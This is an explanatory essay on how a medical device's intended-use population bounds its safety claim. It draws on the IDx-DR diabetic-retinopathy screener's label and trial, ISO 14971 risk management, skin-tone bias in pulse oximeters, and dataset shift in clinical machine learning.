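# The intended-use population as the boundary of a safety specification for clinical AI

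## What is an intended-use population, and who defines it?

A medical device is an instrument, implant, test or piece of software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. Regulators judge a device acceptably safe and effective only for a stated purpose, in stated patients, under stated conditions of use. Those patients, in the specified settings and with the specified equipment, are the device's intended-use population.

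The same rules apply to AI software that helps diagnose or treat patients. For example, a program that screens eye photographs for disease is marketed with a written statement of which patients it may be used on, which camera must take the photographs, and what a doctor may do with the result.

Proposals for AI with mathematical safety guarantees also make bounded claims, and they have three parts. A world model describes mathematically how a system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier certifies that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The certificate does not apply to surroundings that the world model does not describe. For a clinical system, somebody has to decide which patients and hospitals the model must describe, and the intended-use population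 is an obvious candidate because manufacturers already have to write it down.

### The legal terms

A device's intended use, which European and British law call its intended purpose, is what the manufacturer says the device is for. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 bases this on the manufacturer's statements in the label, the instructions for use, promotional or sales material, and the clinical evaluation, which is the manufacturer's assessment of the clinical evidence. In Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 define the term. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, a 2026 report from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), describes the intended purpose as the manufacturer's official claims about the device's function, its target users, the clinical context and how its outputs should influence decisions.

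In the United States, a device's intended use depends on the company's "objective intent". Under the federal rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, evidence of that intent can come from labelling claims, advertising, spoken statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. A company therefore cannot narrow a product's intended use by leaving a purpose off the label while building and selling the product for that purpose. However, knowing that doctors use an authorised device in another way is not enough, on its own, to make that use an intended one.

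Indications for use are narrower than intended use. They specify the condition the device addresses and the patients the manufacturer intends it for. Two programs might share the intended use of finding diabetic eye disease, with one indicated for adults and the other for children. In guidance on general and specific claims, the FDA (the US Food and Drug Administration) lists ways an indication can narrow, including by function, target population, organ, tissue type and disease. The EU Regulation requires much the same information. Instructions for use must state the indications, contraindications, patient target groups and intended users, and the technical file must describe the intended patient population and any criteria for selecting patients.

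Contraindications mark out patients on whom clinicians should not use the device, even where those patients otherwise fit the indications. The label, in the broad sense, is everything the manufacturer states about purpose, patients, users, conditions and warnings, including the instructions for use. (EU law keeps the word for what appears on the device or its packaging, and treats the instructions separately.)

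Off-label use is use for a purpose, patient or condition that the label does not cover. Clinicians do not breach device law merely by using a device off-label. *Understanding regulation of off-label use of medical devices*, from Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), describes such use as a clinical decision at the discretion of the treating clinician, who must obtain the patient's informed consent and tell the patient that the use is off-label. The company supplying the device may not advertise off-label use.

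The phrase "intended use population" appears in American documents. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for manufacturers, gives healthcare settings, input devices, sex and age as examples of how subsets of that population can differ. A US rule on imaging software, in the eCFR, pairs the phrase with "imaging equipment" and requires labelling to describe in detail the patient population for which the device is indicated. Whether a patient belongs to the population can therefore depend on the camera used and the kind of clinic, as well as on the patient's own characteristics.

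### Who sets the boundary

The manufacturer proposes the boundary, and an outside body accepts it, asks for changes or rejects it. In the United States, the FDA first determines a device's intended use during premarket review. According to FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* (2017), the agency typically bases this on the company's own submission, especially the draft labelling. In the EU, the outside body is usually a notified body, an organisation that the authorities designate to assess whether devices conform to the Regulation.

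Manufacturers of low-risk devices can often declare conformity themselves, without that outside check. The MHRA gives TORTUS, a language-model tool that drafts clinical notes from consultations, as a current British example. Its maker has self-declared it as a Class I device, the lowest risk class. Because the intended purpose determines the class, the manufacturer's wording also affects how closely anyone else will examine the device.

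A company and its regulator can begin negotiating the boundary well before the company files its application. For the eye-screening system IDx-DR, the FDA advised on the endpoints, the statistics and the design of the main trial. The trial's entry criteria then became, with small changes, the patient description on the label.

### One label, field by field

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes in the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. IDx-DR, which its maker now sells as LumineticsCore, tests for the disease in the general practitioner's office. A staff member photographs each retina twice, and the software returns a result within seconds without a specialist looking at the pictures. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic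 AI the FDA authorised in any field of medicine.

The FDA indication for IDx-DR is only two sentences long, and the contraindications, warnings and remaining labelling set the rest of the boundary. The indication appears in the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, and in nearly the same words on the manufacturer's American page, Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use*. It covers healthcare providers using the software with one model of camera to detect more than mild diabetic retinopathy in adults who have diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The company also sells the software in Europe, and *Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Devices for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in the European Union* lists it among 13 certified systems available there in October 2025. A separate, undated European version of Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* sets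 a different boundary.

| Field | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | More than mild diabetic retinopathy | More than mild diabetic retinopathy |
| Age | 22 or older | Adults |
| History | Diabetes; no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | Diabetes; no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy |
| Symptoms | No vision loss, blurring or floaters | No persistent vision loss, blurring or floaters |
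| Pregnancy | Contraindicated | Not mentioned |
| Camera | Topcon NW400 only | Digital fundus cameras, no model specified |
| User | Healthcare providers | Healthcare providers |
| Setting | Primary care clinics | Not specified |
| If there is no result | Retest at once or refer | Refer |

A pregnant patient or a photograph from another maker's camera can fall inside the European boundary but outside the American one. The American trial used only the NW400 for the software's images, so the European claim for other cameras has to rest on other evidence.

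The camera field is also the one the manufacturer has since worked to extend in the United States. Digital Diagnostics designed a version for a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one lower-contrast image per eye and captures less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the accompanying study, which enrolled new patients at eight primary care sites in 2023. Version 2.3, cleared in 2022, changed only the software and kept the same indications. For that clearance, the company compared the new version with the old, and Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reports a sensitivity of 87.7% for the new version and 87.4% for the old.

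The requirement of no earlier diagnosis makes this a screening tool. People who already know they have retinopathy need an eye specialist to follow it, and they learn little from a yes-or-no answer about its presence. The makers of a newer rival system applied the same requirement, testing it in people with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*).

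The last field is what the output may be used for. When the FDA authorised the device, CLP Magazine reported that patients with a positive result should be referred to an eye care professional, and those with a negative result should be screened again in 12 months. The Digital Diagnostics warnings rule out using the software to detect any other disease, including glaucoma, or to diagnose diabetes itself. In the trial, the software returned a negative result for six of the eleven participants with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. Those results were not errors under the label, but a patient would have been wrong to take "negative" to mean a healthy eye.

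### The trial behind the label

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people at ten American primary care practices between January and July 2017. IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the study, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to the software and the results until the study ended. Existing clinic staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training. If the software rejected a participant's images three times, the staff dilated the participant's pupils and tried again, as they did for nearly a quarter of participants.

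Certified ophthalmic photographers then took a second, much fuller set of images with a different camera. Three expert readers at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these on the standard research scale for retinopathy, by majority vote and without seeing the software's output. "More than mild" meant level 35 or higher on that scale, or swelling at the centre of the retina, in at least one eye.

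Of the 900 people, 892 completed all procedures. Forty of them lacked a usable grading from the reading centre and 33 had no usable result from the software, which left 819.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software positive | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Software negative | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

The usual measures of a diagnostic test all come from this table. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive (173 of 198, or 87.4%). Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative (556 of 621, or 89.5%). Prevalence is the share of the people tested who have the disease. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct (173 of 238, or 72.7%), and negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct (556 of 581, or 95.7%).

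The headline figures from Abràmoff and colleagues differ slightly from the raw counts because they include a prespecified statistical adjustment. Adjusted sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%), and adjusted specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). Both estimates exceed the thresholds of 85% and 82.5% that the company had discussed with the FDA. The formal test was easier to pass, since the trial only had to reject a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the data are compatible with a true value of, say, 83%.

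The missing patients could also affect the results. Clouded or ungradable lenses were far more common among the 73 people without an analysable result (48%) than among the 819 with one (10%). In a worst-case calculation that counted every missing reading-centre grade against the software, sensitivity fell to 80.7%. Ten of the 33 people for whom the software could give no answer had the disease, which is a good reason for the instruction to retest or refer such patients.

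Abràmoff and colleagues and the FDA both report a prevalence of 23.8%, but 198 of 819 is 24.2%. Either way, the figure partly reflects how the trial found its patients. Partway through, in a planned "enrichment" step, the investigators sought out people with poorly controlled blood sugar so that they would have enough cases to measure sensitivity. That step supplied 319 of the 819 participants. Among the other 500, 97 had the disease, a prevalence of 19.4%. At that prevalence, and with the adjusted sensitivity and specificity, about 69% of positive results would be correct, compared with 73% in the trial as a whole. The predictive values therefore depend on the mix of patients, even when the software and its error rates stay the same.

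### Four groups of patients

IDx-DR has four different sets of patients: those in its training data, those it was tested on, those its label covers and those a clinic sees. Discussions of clinical AI often fail to distinguish between these sets.

The developers trained separate detectors for each kind of lesion, such as haemorrhages and fatty deposits, on more than a million small patches cut from retinal images of people with and without retinopathy. One patient can supply many patches, so this figure is not the number of patients. The word "validation" can add to the confusion, because machine-learning researchers often use it for part of tuning. The FDA asks companies not to do so in their applications. It calls training and tuning "development", and reserves "validation" for objective evidence that a device consistently meets the requirements of a specific intended use.

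An almost identical version of the system had earlier reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, roughly ten points higher than its result in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues expected a drop, and attributed it to a stricter reference standard, photographs taken by novices, and recruitment that did less to favour easy cases. The clinic figure is the relevant one for the label, because the patients, operators and rooms in the clinics resemble those the label covers.

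The label still covers more kinds of people than the trial could examine. It places no limit on race or ethnicity, but only 12 of the 819 participants were Asian and three were American Indian or Alaska Native. At the trial's prevalence, 12 people would include about three cases of disease, too few to estimate sensitivity. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race overall. They also argue that the lesions look the same whatever the patient's ancestry, so software built to detect them should carry a low risk of racial bias. This argument from mechanism is reasonable, but for the smallest groups, support for the label rests almost entirely on it rather than on trial data.

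Some of the patients a clinic screens may be off-label, such as a woman who is pregnant or a man who did not mention his blurred vision. But even a clinic that keeps strictly to the label can see a different mix of people from the trial. Specificity was higher in participants over 65, probably because younger retinas often have a reflective surface layer that the software can mistake for a sign of disease. A practice whose patients with diabetes are mostly in their thirties could therefore expect more false alarms than the published figure implies, even if all of them are within the intended-use population.

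## Why is a device's risk acceptable only for that population?

Every diagnostic device gives some wrong results, and a regulator that authorises a device accepts that some patients will receive them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the wrong results do and how much good the right ones do, and both depend on who takes the test. Manufacturers have to weigh that harm and good before they sell a device, through a process called risk management.

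The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), sets out the risk management process for all medical devices, including software. ISO confirmed this edition as current in March 2025. The standard defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", so a device can be safe in this sense and still hurt people.

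The standard sets no acceptable level of risk. Its drafters thought a universal level would be meaningless across so many kinds of device, and that local laws, customs and values were a better guide. Each manufacturer therefore writes its own risk acceptability criteria, its rules for deciding whether a risk may remain. *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), the Bureau of Indian Standards' unchanged adoption of ISO's companion guidance, advises manufacturers to set these criteria before they assess any risks, since a company that has already seen its risk estimates could choose criteria to fit them. The criteria may differ between types of device, depending partly on the intended patients.

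### The steps, and where the patients come in

The manufacturer starts by documenting the intended use, which under ISO's standard typically includes the medical condition, patient population, users and setting. The manufacturer must also document reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning uses it does not intend but can predict from ordinary human behaviour. The guidance counts deliberate use for another medical application as such misuse and, for laboratory tests, gives the example of reporting a result for a contraindicated or unvalidated clinical use.

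The risk analysis for a retinal screening program should therefore cover what happens if a clinic tests a pregnant patient, even though the American label for IDx-DR rules this out. The analysis thus includes harms to some patients outside the intended-use population, but when the manufacturer later weighs risk against benefit, the standard lets it count only the benefits of the intended use.

Next, the manufacturer lists hazards, which are potential sources of harm, and the situations in which people would be exposed to them. For a diagnostic test, the main hazard is a wrong or late result, and the hazardous situation usually begins when a clinician receives it. This can happen without a malfunction, and the guidance treats a test's ordinary rates of false positives and false negatives as hazards of normal use. Some hazards arise only in certain patients, such as those taking a drug that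 interferes with a blood test, or those from a population with different normal levels of the measured substance.

For each hazardous situation, the manufacturer then estimates how likely harm is and how severe it would be. The guidance suggests splitting the probability in two:

*P* = *P*₁ × *P*₂

*P*₁ is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and *P*₂ is the probability that it leads to a particular harm. In the guidance's example, a manufacturer assigns the wrong values to the material that laboratories use to calibrate a blood analyser. The analyser reports glucose levels that are too high, and a laboratory passes one of these results to a clinician, who treats the patient based on it. People who know the device and the laboratory estimate *P*₁, and people who know the medicine estimate *P*₂.

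A device's risk depends on the patients it is used on. In a screening program, the chance of a missed case depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. The chance that a missed case leads to harm depends on how advanced the disease is and whether another doctor is likely to catch it. The severity of the harm can also vary, because an error that does little to a healthy adult may badly hurt someone who is already seriously ill.

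The guidance advises manufacturers to judge a risk on severity alone when they cannot estimate its probability, and gives software failure as an example. A trial of a diagnostic AI can provide an error rate for patients like those enrolled, but the manufacturer may have no credible rate for very different patients. For those patients, a risk that looked acceptable because it was rare would have to be acceptable on severity alone.

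The manufacturer compares each risk estimate with its criteria, often using a grid of probability against severity. If a risk doesn't meet them, the manufacturer has to reduce it. The standard ranks an inherently safer design first, then protective measures such as alarms, then information such as warnings and training. Contraindications, such as the guidance's example "Do not use with neonates", belong to the last group.

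The boundary of the intended-use population therefore defines whom the safety judgement covers and also serves as a risk control. It controls risk by giving users information, the kind of control that ISO ranks lowest, and this works only if users can follow the information and are likely to do so. The Bureau of Indian Standards text also warns that documents written for laboratory staff do not always reach the clinicians who act on the results.

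Some risks will still fail the criteria after the manufacturer has reduced them as far as practicable. The manufacturer may then gather evidence on whether the benefits of the intended use, excluding business and economic advantages, outweigh such a risk. If the evidence does not show that they do, the manufacturer can change the device or its intended use. Unless it does so, the risk remains unacceptable. Finally, the manufacturer weighs all the remaining risks together against the benefits, whether or not each one passed individually.

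A manufacturer can make an unacceptable risk acceptable without altering the device, by changing the intended use to drop a group of patients from the label, so acceptability depends on the population. According to the guidance, the nature and degree of a device's benefits can also depend on the patient population. Narrowing the label can therefore improve the balance of benefit and risk by removing people who had little to gain.

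A risk can also stop being acceptable over time, even if the device performs exactly as before, for example because a better alternative has appeared. The manufacturer must keep collecting information after the device goes on sale and check whether every risk is still acceptable.

### What the machine-learning guidance adds

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards body, wrote the first widely used guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, published in its 2023 edition as AAMI TIR 34971. In its 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommends that manufacturers follow ISO 14971 together with CR34971, the version of the guide it recognises. The FDA also asks manufacturers to explain on the label how performance varies across important patient subgroups, geographic sites and data collection equipment.

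Technical specification 24971-2, an international successor that builds on AAMI's report, came out in June 2026. According to its abstract from ISO (2026), it does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. The final draft, which Slovenia's standards body circulated as SIST's *Medical devices* (2026), explains what the existing steps in ISO 14971 involve when a device learns from data, but adds no new process or requirements.

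The draft distinguishes the criteria for accepting a model from the criteria for accepting a risk. A requirement that sensitivity exceed 85% is a model criterion, but whether the risk of missing up to 15% of cases is tolerable depends on what happens to those patients. A model could therefore meet the same performance target in two populations and pose an acceptable risk in only one of them. The draft advises setting the model criteria at the start, for the same reason that ISO gives for setting the risk criteria early. It also recommends that the risk team know where the training and test data came from and what the data mean in clinical practice.

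The specification is less helpful on numbers. In its review of the published version, *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), NSF praises the table of hazards, which covers problems such as poor data, bias and excessive trust in the output. But NSF found that the specification mentions but does not develop matters such as how large a sample a target population requires and how much drift should trigger action, so manufacturers have to supply their own statistics. NSF also criticises the exclusion of language models as hard to apply, because they are machine-learning models under the specification's own definition and some devices use them only to sort cases into fixed categories.

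Regulators have taken an approach similar to ISO's. In April 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), which works to harmonise device rules across countries, published a draft titled *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*. It keeps the risk framework used for other devices and adds a list of risks particular to AI. These include poor performance in demographic groups with little training data, changes in the patients a device is used on, and use in a context other than the one in which the manufacturer validated it.

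### The argument, premise by premise

These rules support an argument with four premises:

1. A device is safe if its risks are acceptable.
2. The size of a risk depends on the probability and severity of harm, which vary with the patients.
3. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on criteria chosen for a particular intended use, and on benefits, which also vary with the patients.
4. The manufacturer made its estimates of harm and benefit for the intended-use population.

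The finding of acceptable safety therefore applies to the intended-use population, and extending it to other patients requires further evidence or argument.

The manufacturer has shown a device's risk to be acceptable only for the intended-use population, but the risk may also be acceptable for people outside the label. The American label for IDx-DR, for example, starts at age 22. The manufacturer has not shown that the risk is acceptable for a 21-year-old, although nobody would expect the software to fail on a patient one day too young for the label.

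The second premise also holds better for some hazards than for others. Faulty insulation can shock a patient with or without diabetes, so a finding about electrical safety might transfer easily between those groups. ISO allows a manufacturer to start from the risk analysis of a similar device if the manufacturer systematically evaluates how the differences matter. The same approach could justify extending a finding from one population to a similar one, but someone would still have to evaluate how the differences between the populations matter.

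The fourth premise is the most likely to be false in practice. Even within the intended-use population, the manufacturer's estimate is an extrapolation for groups that the supporting trial barely sampled, such as Asian patients in the IDx-DR trial.

ISO 14971 also does not cover the decision whether to use a device on a particular patient. Acceptability in the standard is a judgement about a group, so a clinician who knows the patient's health and wishes may reasonably decline to use a device that is acceptable for the population as a whole.

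### One device in two populations

Suppose clinics use a screening device with 87% sensitivity and 90% specificity, close to the results of the IDx-DR trial, on 10,000 people in each of two populations. In the first, 24% of people have the disease, about the same as in that trial. In the second, which is hypothetical, only 2% do.

To compare harm with benefit, suppose also that finding a case does 10 units of good and a false referral does 2 units of harm. These weights are illustrative value judgements, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

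| | 24% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 2,400 | 200 |
| Cases found (true positives) | 2,088 | 174 |
| Cases missed (false negatives) | 312 | 26 |
| False referrals (false positives) | 760 | 980 |
| Positive predictive value | 73% | 15% |
| Value of cases found | +20,880 | +1,740 |
| Cost of false referrals | −1,520 | −1,960 |
| Net benefit | +19,360 | −220 |

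As in the IDx-DR trial, positive results are less reliable where the disease is rarer. Here the lower prevalence also makes a clearly worthwhile program slightly harmful, even though the software is the same.

Most of the change comes from the benefits. The value of the cases found falls by more than 90%, while the harm from false referrals rises by less than a third. A manufacturer that looked only at the probability of harm, without weighing the risks against the benefits, could easily miss this decisive difference. In one of the guidance's example grids, the highest of five probability bands begins at one in a thousand. Both populations fall in that band, with a 7.6% chance of a false referral in the first and 9.8% in the second.

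The tipping point is easy to calculate. If *p* is the prevalence, the net benefit per person tested is

10 × 0.87 × *p* − 2 × 0.10 × (1 − *p*) = 8.9*p* − 0.2

This equals zero when *p* is about 2.2%. With these weights, the program does more good than harm in any population where the disease is more common than that.

The prevalence at which screening becomes worthwhile depends on the ratio of the benefit of finding a case to the harm of a false referral. At 24% prevalence, screening is worthwhile if that ratio is above about 0.36. At 2%, the ratio must be above about 5.6. The example uses a ratio of 5, so screening is worthwhile in the first population but falls just short in the second. With a ratio of 6, it would be worthwhile in both. A change of population can therefore reverse the verdict, but it doesn't always.

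The calculation also assumes that people with missed disease are no worse off than if they had never taken the test. This may understate the harm, because a negative result could persuade someone to skip an eye examination. If each missed case counted as 5 units of harm, the net benefit would be +17,800 in the first population and −350 in the second, which leaves both conclusions unchanged.

The IDx-DR indication does not specify prevalence, so the prevalence at a clinic could fall below such a tipping point even if the clinic tests only patients the label covers. The boundary regulators approve lists patient characteristics and conditions of use, but it does not fix every quantity that affects the balance of harm and benefit.

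### When an average hides a group at risk

A device's risk can be acceptable on average across its intended-use population but unacceptable for some people in it. Pulse oximeters are a well-documented example. Like many AI devices, they estimate a medical quantity from a signal, though they are not AI systems.

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a fingertip to estimate oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. It can do this without a blood sample because haemoglobin absorbs the two kinds of light differently depending on whether it is carrying oxygen. Skin pigment also affects how much light gets through. If the device does not fully correct for this, it can report a normal oxygen level in a patient whose level is dangerously low.

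The best recent evidence comes from England, where *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (2026) examined five fingertip models that the National Health Service had given to COVID patients to use at home. Between June 2022 and August 2024, the study compared the oximeters' readings with the arterial oxygen saturation of 903 critically ill adults in 24 intensive care units.

Scimex's *At-home blood oxygen monitoring devices less accurate on people with darker skin* reports that the devices read, on average, only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin, but the difference in missed cases was much larger. A miss was an oximeter reading above 94% when the patient's true saturation was 92% or lower. Across the five models, the miss rate ranged from 1.2% to 26.9% for a typical patient with light skin, and from 7.6% to 62.2% for a typical patient with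 dark skin. Depending on the model, a low oxygen level was 2.3 to 7.1 times as likely to be missed in the patient with darker skin.

A small shift in readings can have this effect because clinicians act on a cut-off. Many patients with low oxygen have readings just below it, and adding a single point moves some of them above it. False alarms became less common with darker skin for the same reason. However, *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* also found that the devices' overall ability to distinguish low from normal oxygen tended to decline as skin became darker, so a different cut-off for patients with darker skin would probably not solve the whole problem.

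Older American data show the same pattern. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for clinicians, cites a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of patients whose oximeters showed an oxygen saturation of 92% to 96%. True saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of the Black patients and 3.6% of the white patients. A later analysis, *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, puts Black patients' relative risk of hidden low oxygen at 2.1 with commercial oximeters calibrated under FDA procedures. It attributes the excess risk to small differences in the average error and in how widely the errors spread.

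An average can conceal the problem. In the English figures, the largest gap between skin tones was 35.3 percentage points, which is exactly the difference between 62.2% and 26.9%, so those two miss rates probably belong to the same oximeter. If that oximeter were used on 1,000 patients with low oxygen, 900 with light skin and 100 with dark skin, it would miss about 242 of the first group and 62 of the second, or 30% overall. If the manufacturer's criterion allowed one missed case in three, the device would pass, even though it missed most of the patients with dark skin.

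The participants were in intensive care, while the home scheme served people who were well enough to be at home. The researchers acknowledge that this may limit how far their findings generalise. Miss rates could well differ at home, although it is hard to see why the direction of the error would reverse.

An average over the intended-use population is therefore not enough to show that a device is safe for the people in it. ISO 14971 requires a risk estimate for each hazardous situation, and a manufacturer could treat "reading too high in a patient with dark skin" as a separate situation. The guidance for laboratory tests similarly advises manufacturers to analyse different use environments separately and to address the worst case. The number of patient subgroups that can be analysed this way is limited, because each needs enough participants to produce a useful estimate. Manufacturers have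 to choose which groups to examine, and a known physical mechanism, such as skin pigment absorbing light, is a strong reason to include a group.

Excluding people with darker skin from the label would make the safety claim more accurate but would also deny them a useful device. In an editorial published with the English study, researchers argued against abandoning pulse oximetry and called for regulation to catch up with the science, according to BMJ Group (2026). ISO's ranking of risk controls also favours fixing the device. The analysis of melanin-associated bias suggests doing this by replacing the usual light sources, which emit a range of wavelengths, with sources that each emit a single wavelength.

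The FDA has been slow to change its requirements. Researchers first reported the problem nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, and the agency's 2013 guidance tried to encourage testing across skin pigments. The FDA warned patients and clinicians about the limitation in 2021, held advisory meetings in 2022 and 2024, and issued new draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, in January 2025.

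According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the draft asks manufacturers to test more people and to assess their skin tone both by eye, on a standard colour scale, and with an objective measurement. Undark (2025) adds that oximeters shown to be accurate across skin tones could carry a statement on the label, and that the FDA proposed to publish a list of them. Manufacturers of existing models could submit new data for the agency to review within 30 days. In June 2026, the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* page still described the guidance as a draft, with the 2013 version to remain in place until the new one is final.

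## How do changes in patients or hospitals break a performance claim?

A performance claim such as "87% sensitivity" is an average over the patients in a test. The same software can perform differently at another hospital with a different mix of patients, different equipment or different treatment practices. Any difference between the data used to support a claim and the data the software receives in use is called a dataset shift. Manufacturers can correct a claim for some shifts by recalculating it from the old test results, but other shifts require new data.

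### The three basic shifts

Let *X* be the input, such as a retinal photograph, and *Y* the outcome, such as whether the patient has the disease. The joint distribution *P*(*X*, *Y*) gives the probability of every combination of input and outcome in a population. It splits into two factors in two different ways:

*P*(*X*, *Y*) = *P*(*Y* | *X*) × *P*(*X*)

*P*(*X*, *Y*) = *P*(*X* | *Y*) × *P*(*Y*)

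The vertical bar means "given". In the first line, *P*(*X*) is the mix of photographs a clinic takes, and *P*(*Y* | *X*) is the chance of disease given a particular photograph. In the second line, *P*(*Y*) is how common the disease is, and *P*(*X* | *Y*) describes how diseased and healthy eyes look in photographs.

In a covariate shift, *P*(*X*) changes but *P*(*Y* | *X*) does not. For example, a clinic might see more older patients, while the probability of disease for any given photograph stays the same. In a prevalence shift, *P*(*Y*) changes but *P*(*X* | *Y*) does not, so the disease becomes rarer or more common but looks the same.

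In a concept shift, the relation between input and outcome, *P*(*Y* | *X*), changes. A prevalence shift also changes this relation, because a patient with the same suspicious photograph is more likely to have the disease where it is common. The term "concept shift" is therefore most useful for changes that prevalence cannot explain.

A pure prevalence shift changes the predictive values but not sensitivity or specificity, which depend only on *P*(*X* | *Y*). A covariate shift can change all four figures. The software's answer for any particular photograph is as likely to be correct as before, but the clinic may now take more of the photographs that the software is likely to get wrong.

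It helps to know whether the disease causes the input or the input causes the recorded outcome. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) suggest asking whether digitally editing the image first would have changed the outcome. Editing a photograph of a patient's skin would not change a laboratory's biopsy result, because the disease caused both the result and the appearance of the skin. It might well change a dermatologist's label of "suspicious", which is based on the photograph. Prevalence shifts belong to the first kind of task. In the second kind, a hospital can also change the recorded outcome by using a different grading scale or less experienced graders, which is a concept shift even if the patients are the same.

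### A fall in sensitivity with every patient on the label

Suppose a program detects 95% of cases with typical signs of a disease and 70% of cases with atypical signs, and its label covers both. In the trial, 10% of the patients with the disease were atypical, so the overall sensitivity was

0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 70% = 92.5%

At another hospital, half of the patients with the disease are atypical. There the overall sensitivity is

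0.50 × 95% + 0.50 × 70% = 82.5%

The program performs as before on each type of patient, and every patient is still within the labeled intended use, but it now misses 175 of every 1,000 cases instead of 75. If the manufacturer had promised a sensitivity of at least 85%, the claim would fail at any hospital where more than 40% of cases were atypical. Prevalence doesn't affect this result, because sensitivity is calculated only from people who have the disease.

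Differences in severity can also change a system's sensitivity. IDx-DR detects "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy, which ranges from modest damage to advanced disease. A clinic that screens its patients every year will mostly find recent damage, while a clinic in an area that has never had screening will find a larger share of advanced cases, which are usually easier to see. The system's sensitivity could therefore differ between the two clinics even if the prevalence were the same.

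How researchers recruit patients can create a dataset shift before a device goes on sale. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) gives the example of a 2017 competition to predict lung cancer from scans. The people scanned had to be smokers without recent problems such as pneumonia. In a broader group of patients, a program could misclassify signs of another disease as cancer, and this error would not show up in the competition's test data.

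### Scanners, laboratories and missing data

A change of equipment can alter a program's input even when the patient hasn't changed. Castro and colleagues treat an image as an imperfect measurement of the patient's anatomy, and call a change in that measurement an acquisition shift. In their example, developers train a program on research scans from a powerful MRI scanner, and a hospital then uses the program with a weaker scanner.

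Researchers often class scanner differences as covariate shift, as *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) does. This is right only if a given image still indicates the same chance of disease. Suppose a program flags patients whose level of some blood marker is above 50, and the laboratory buys an analyser that reads 10% higher. A patient who would have scored 46 now scores 50.6 and gets a flag. A score of 50.6 no longer indicates the same risk as before, so this is a concept shift for the program, even though the disease itself has not changed.

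In pathology, the study of tissue under a microscope, such variation can come from tissue processing, staining chemicals and digital scanners, according to *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026). *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) reports that a program can give different outputs for the same piece of tissue when it is imaged on different scanners.

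Hospital records add the problem of missing data. A blood test may be missing by chance, for a reason the record shows (such as the patient's age), or for a reason connected with the missing value itself. The third is common because doctors order tests when they are worried. If doctors measure lactate only when they suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, a missing result suggests that the patient looked well. But at a hospital that measures lactate in everyone, a missing result might only mean that a sample was lost.

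A model can learn a lot from such habits. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of about 42.9 million hospital stays. Models that used only administrative data and records of staff activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes, came close to the published results of models that used the full record.

They also describe an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system. Its AUC was 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The AUC fell to 0.47 when researchers also excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment. The model was apparently relying on signs that doctors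 already suspected sepsis, which would not help a doctor who had no such suspicion. However, the exclusion also changed which patients were compared, so the drop in AUC does not measure this effect exactly. In a newer version, a similar restriction lowered the AUC only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

Changes in record-keeping can also invalidate a performance claim. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* describes how new diagnosis codes during the COVID-19 pandemic worsened the performance of models that relied on the old pattern of codes.

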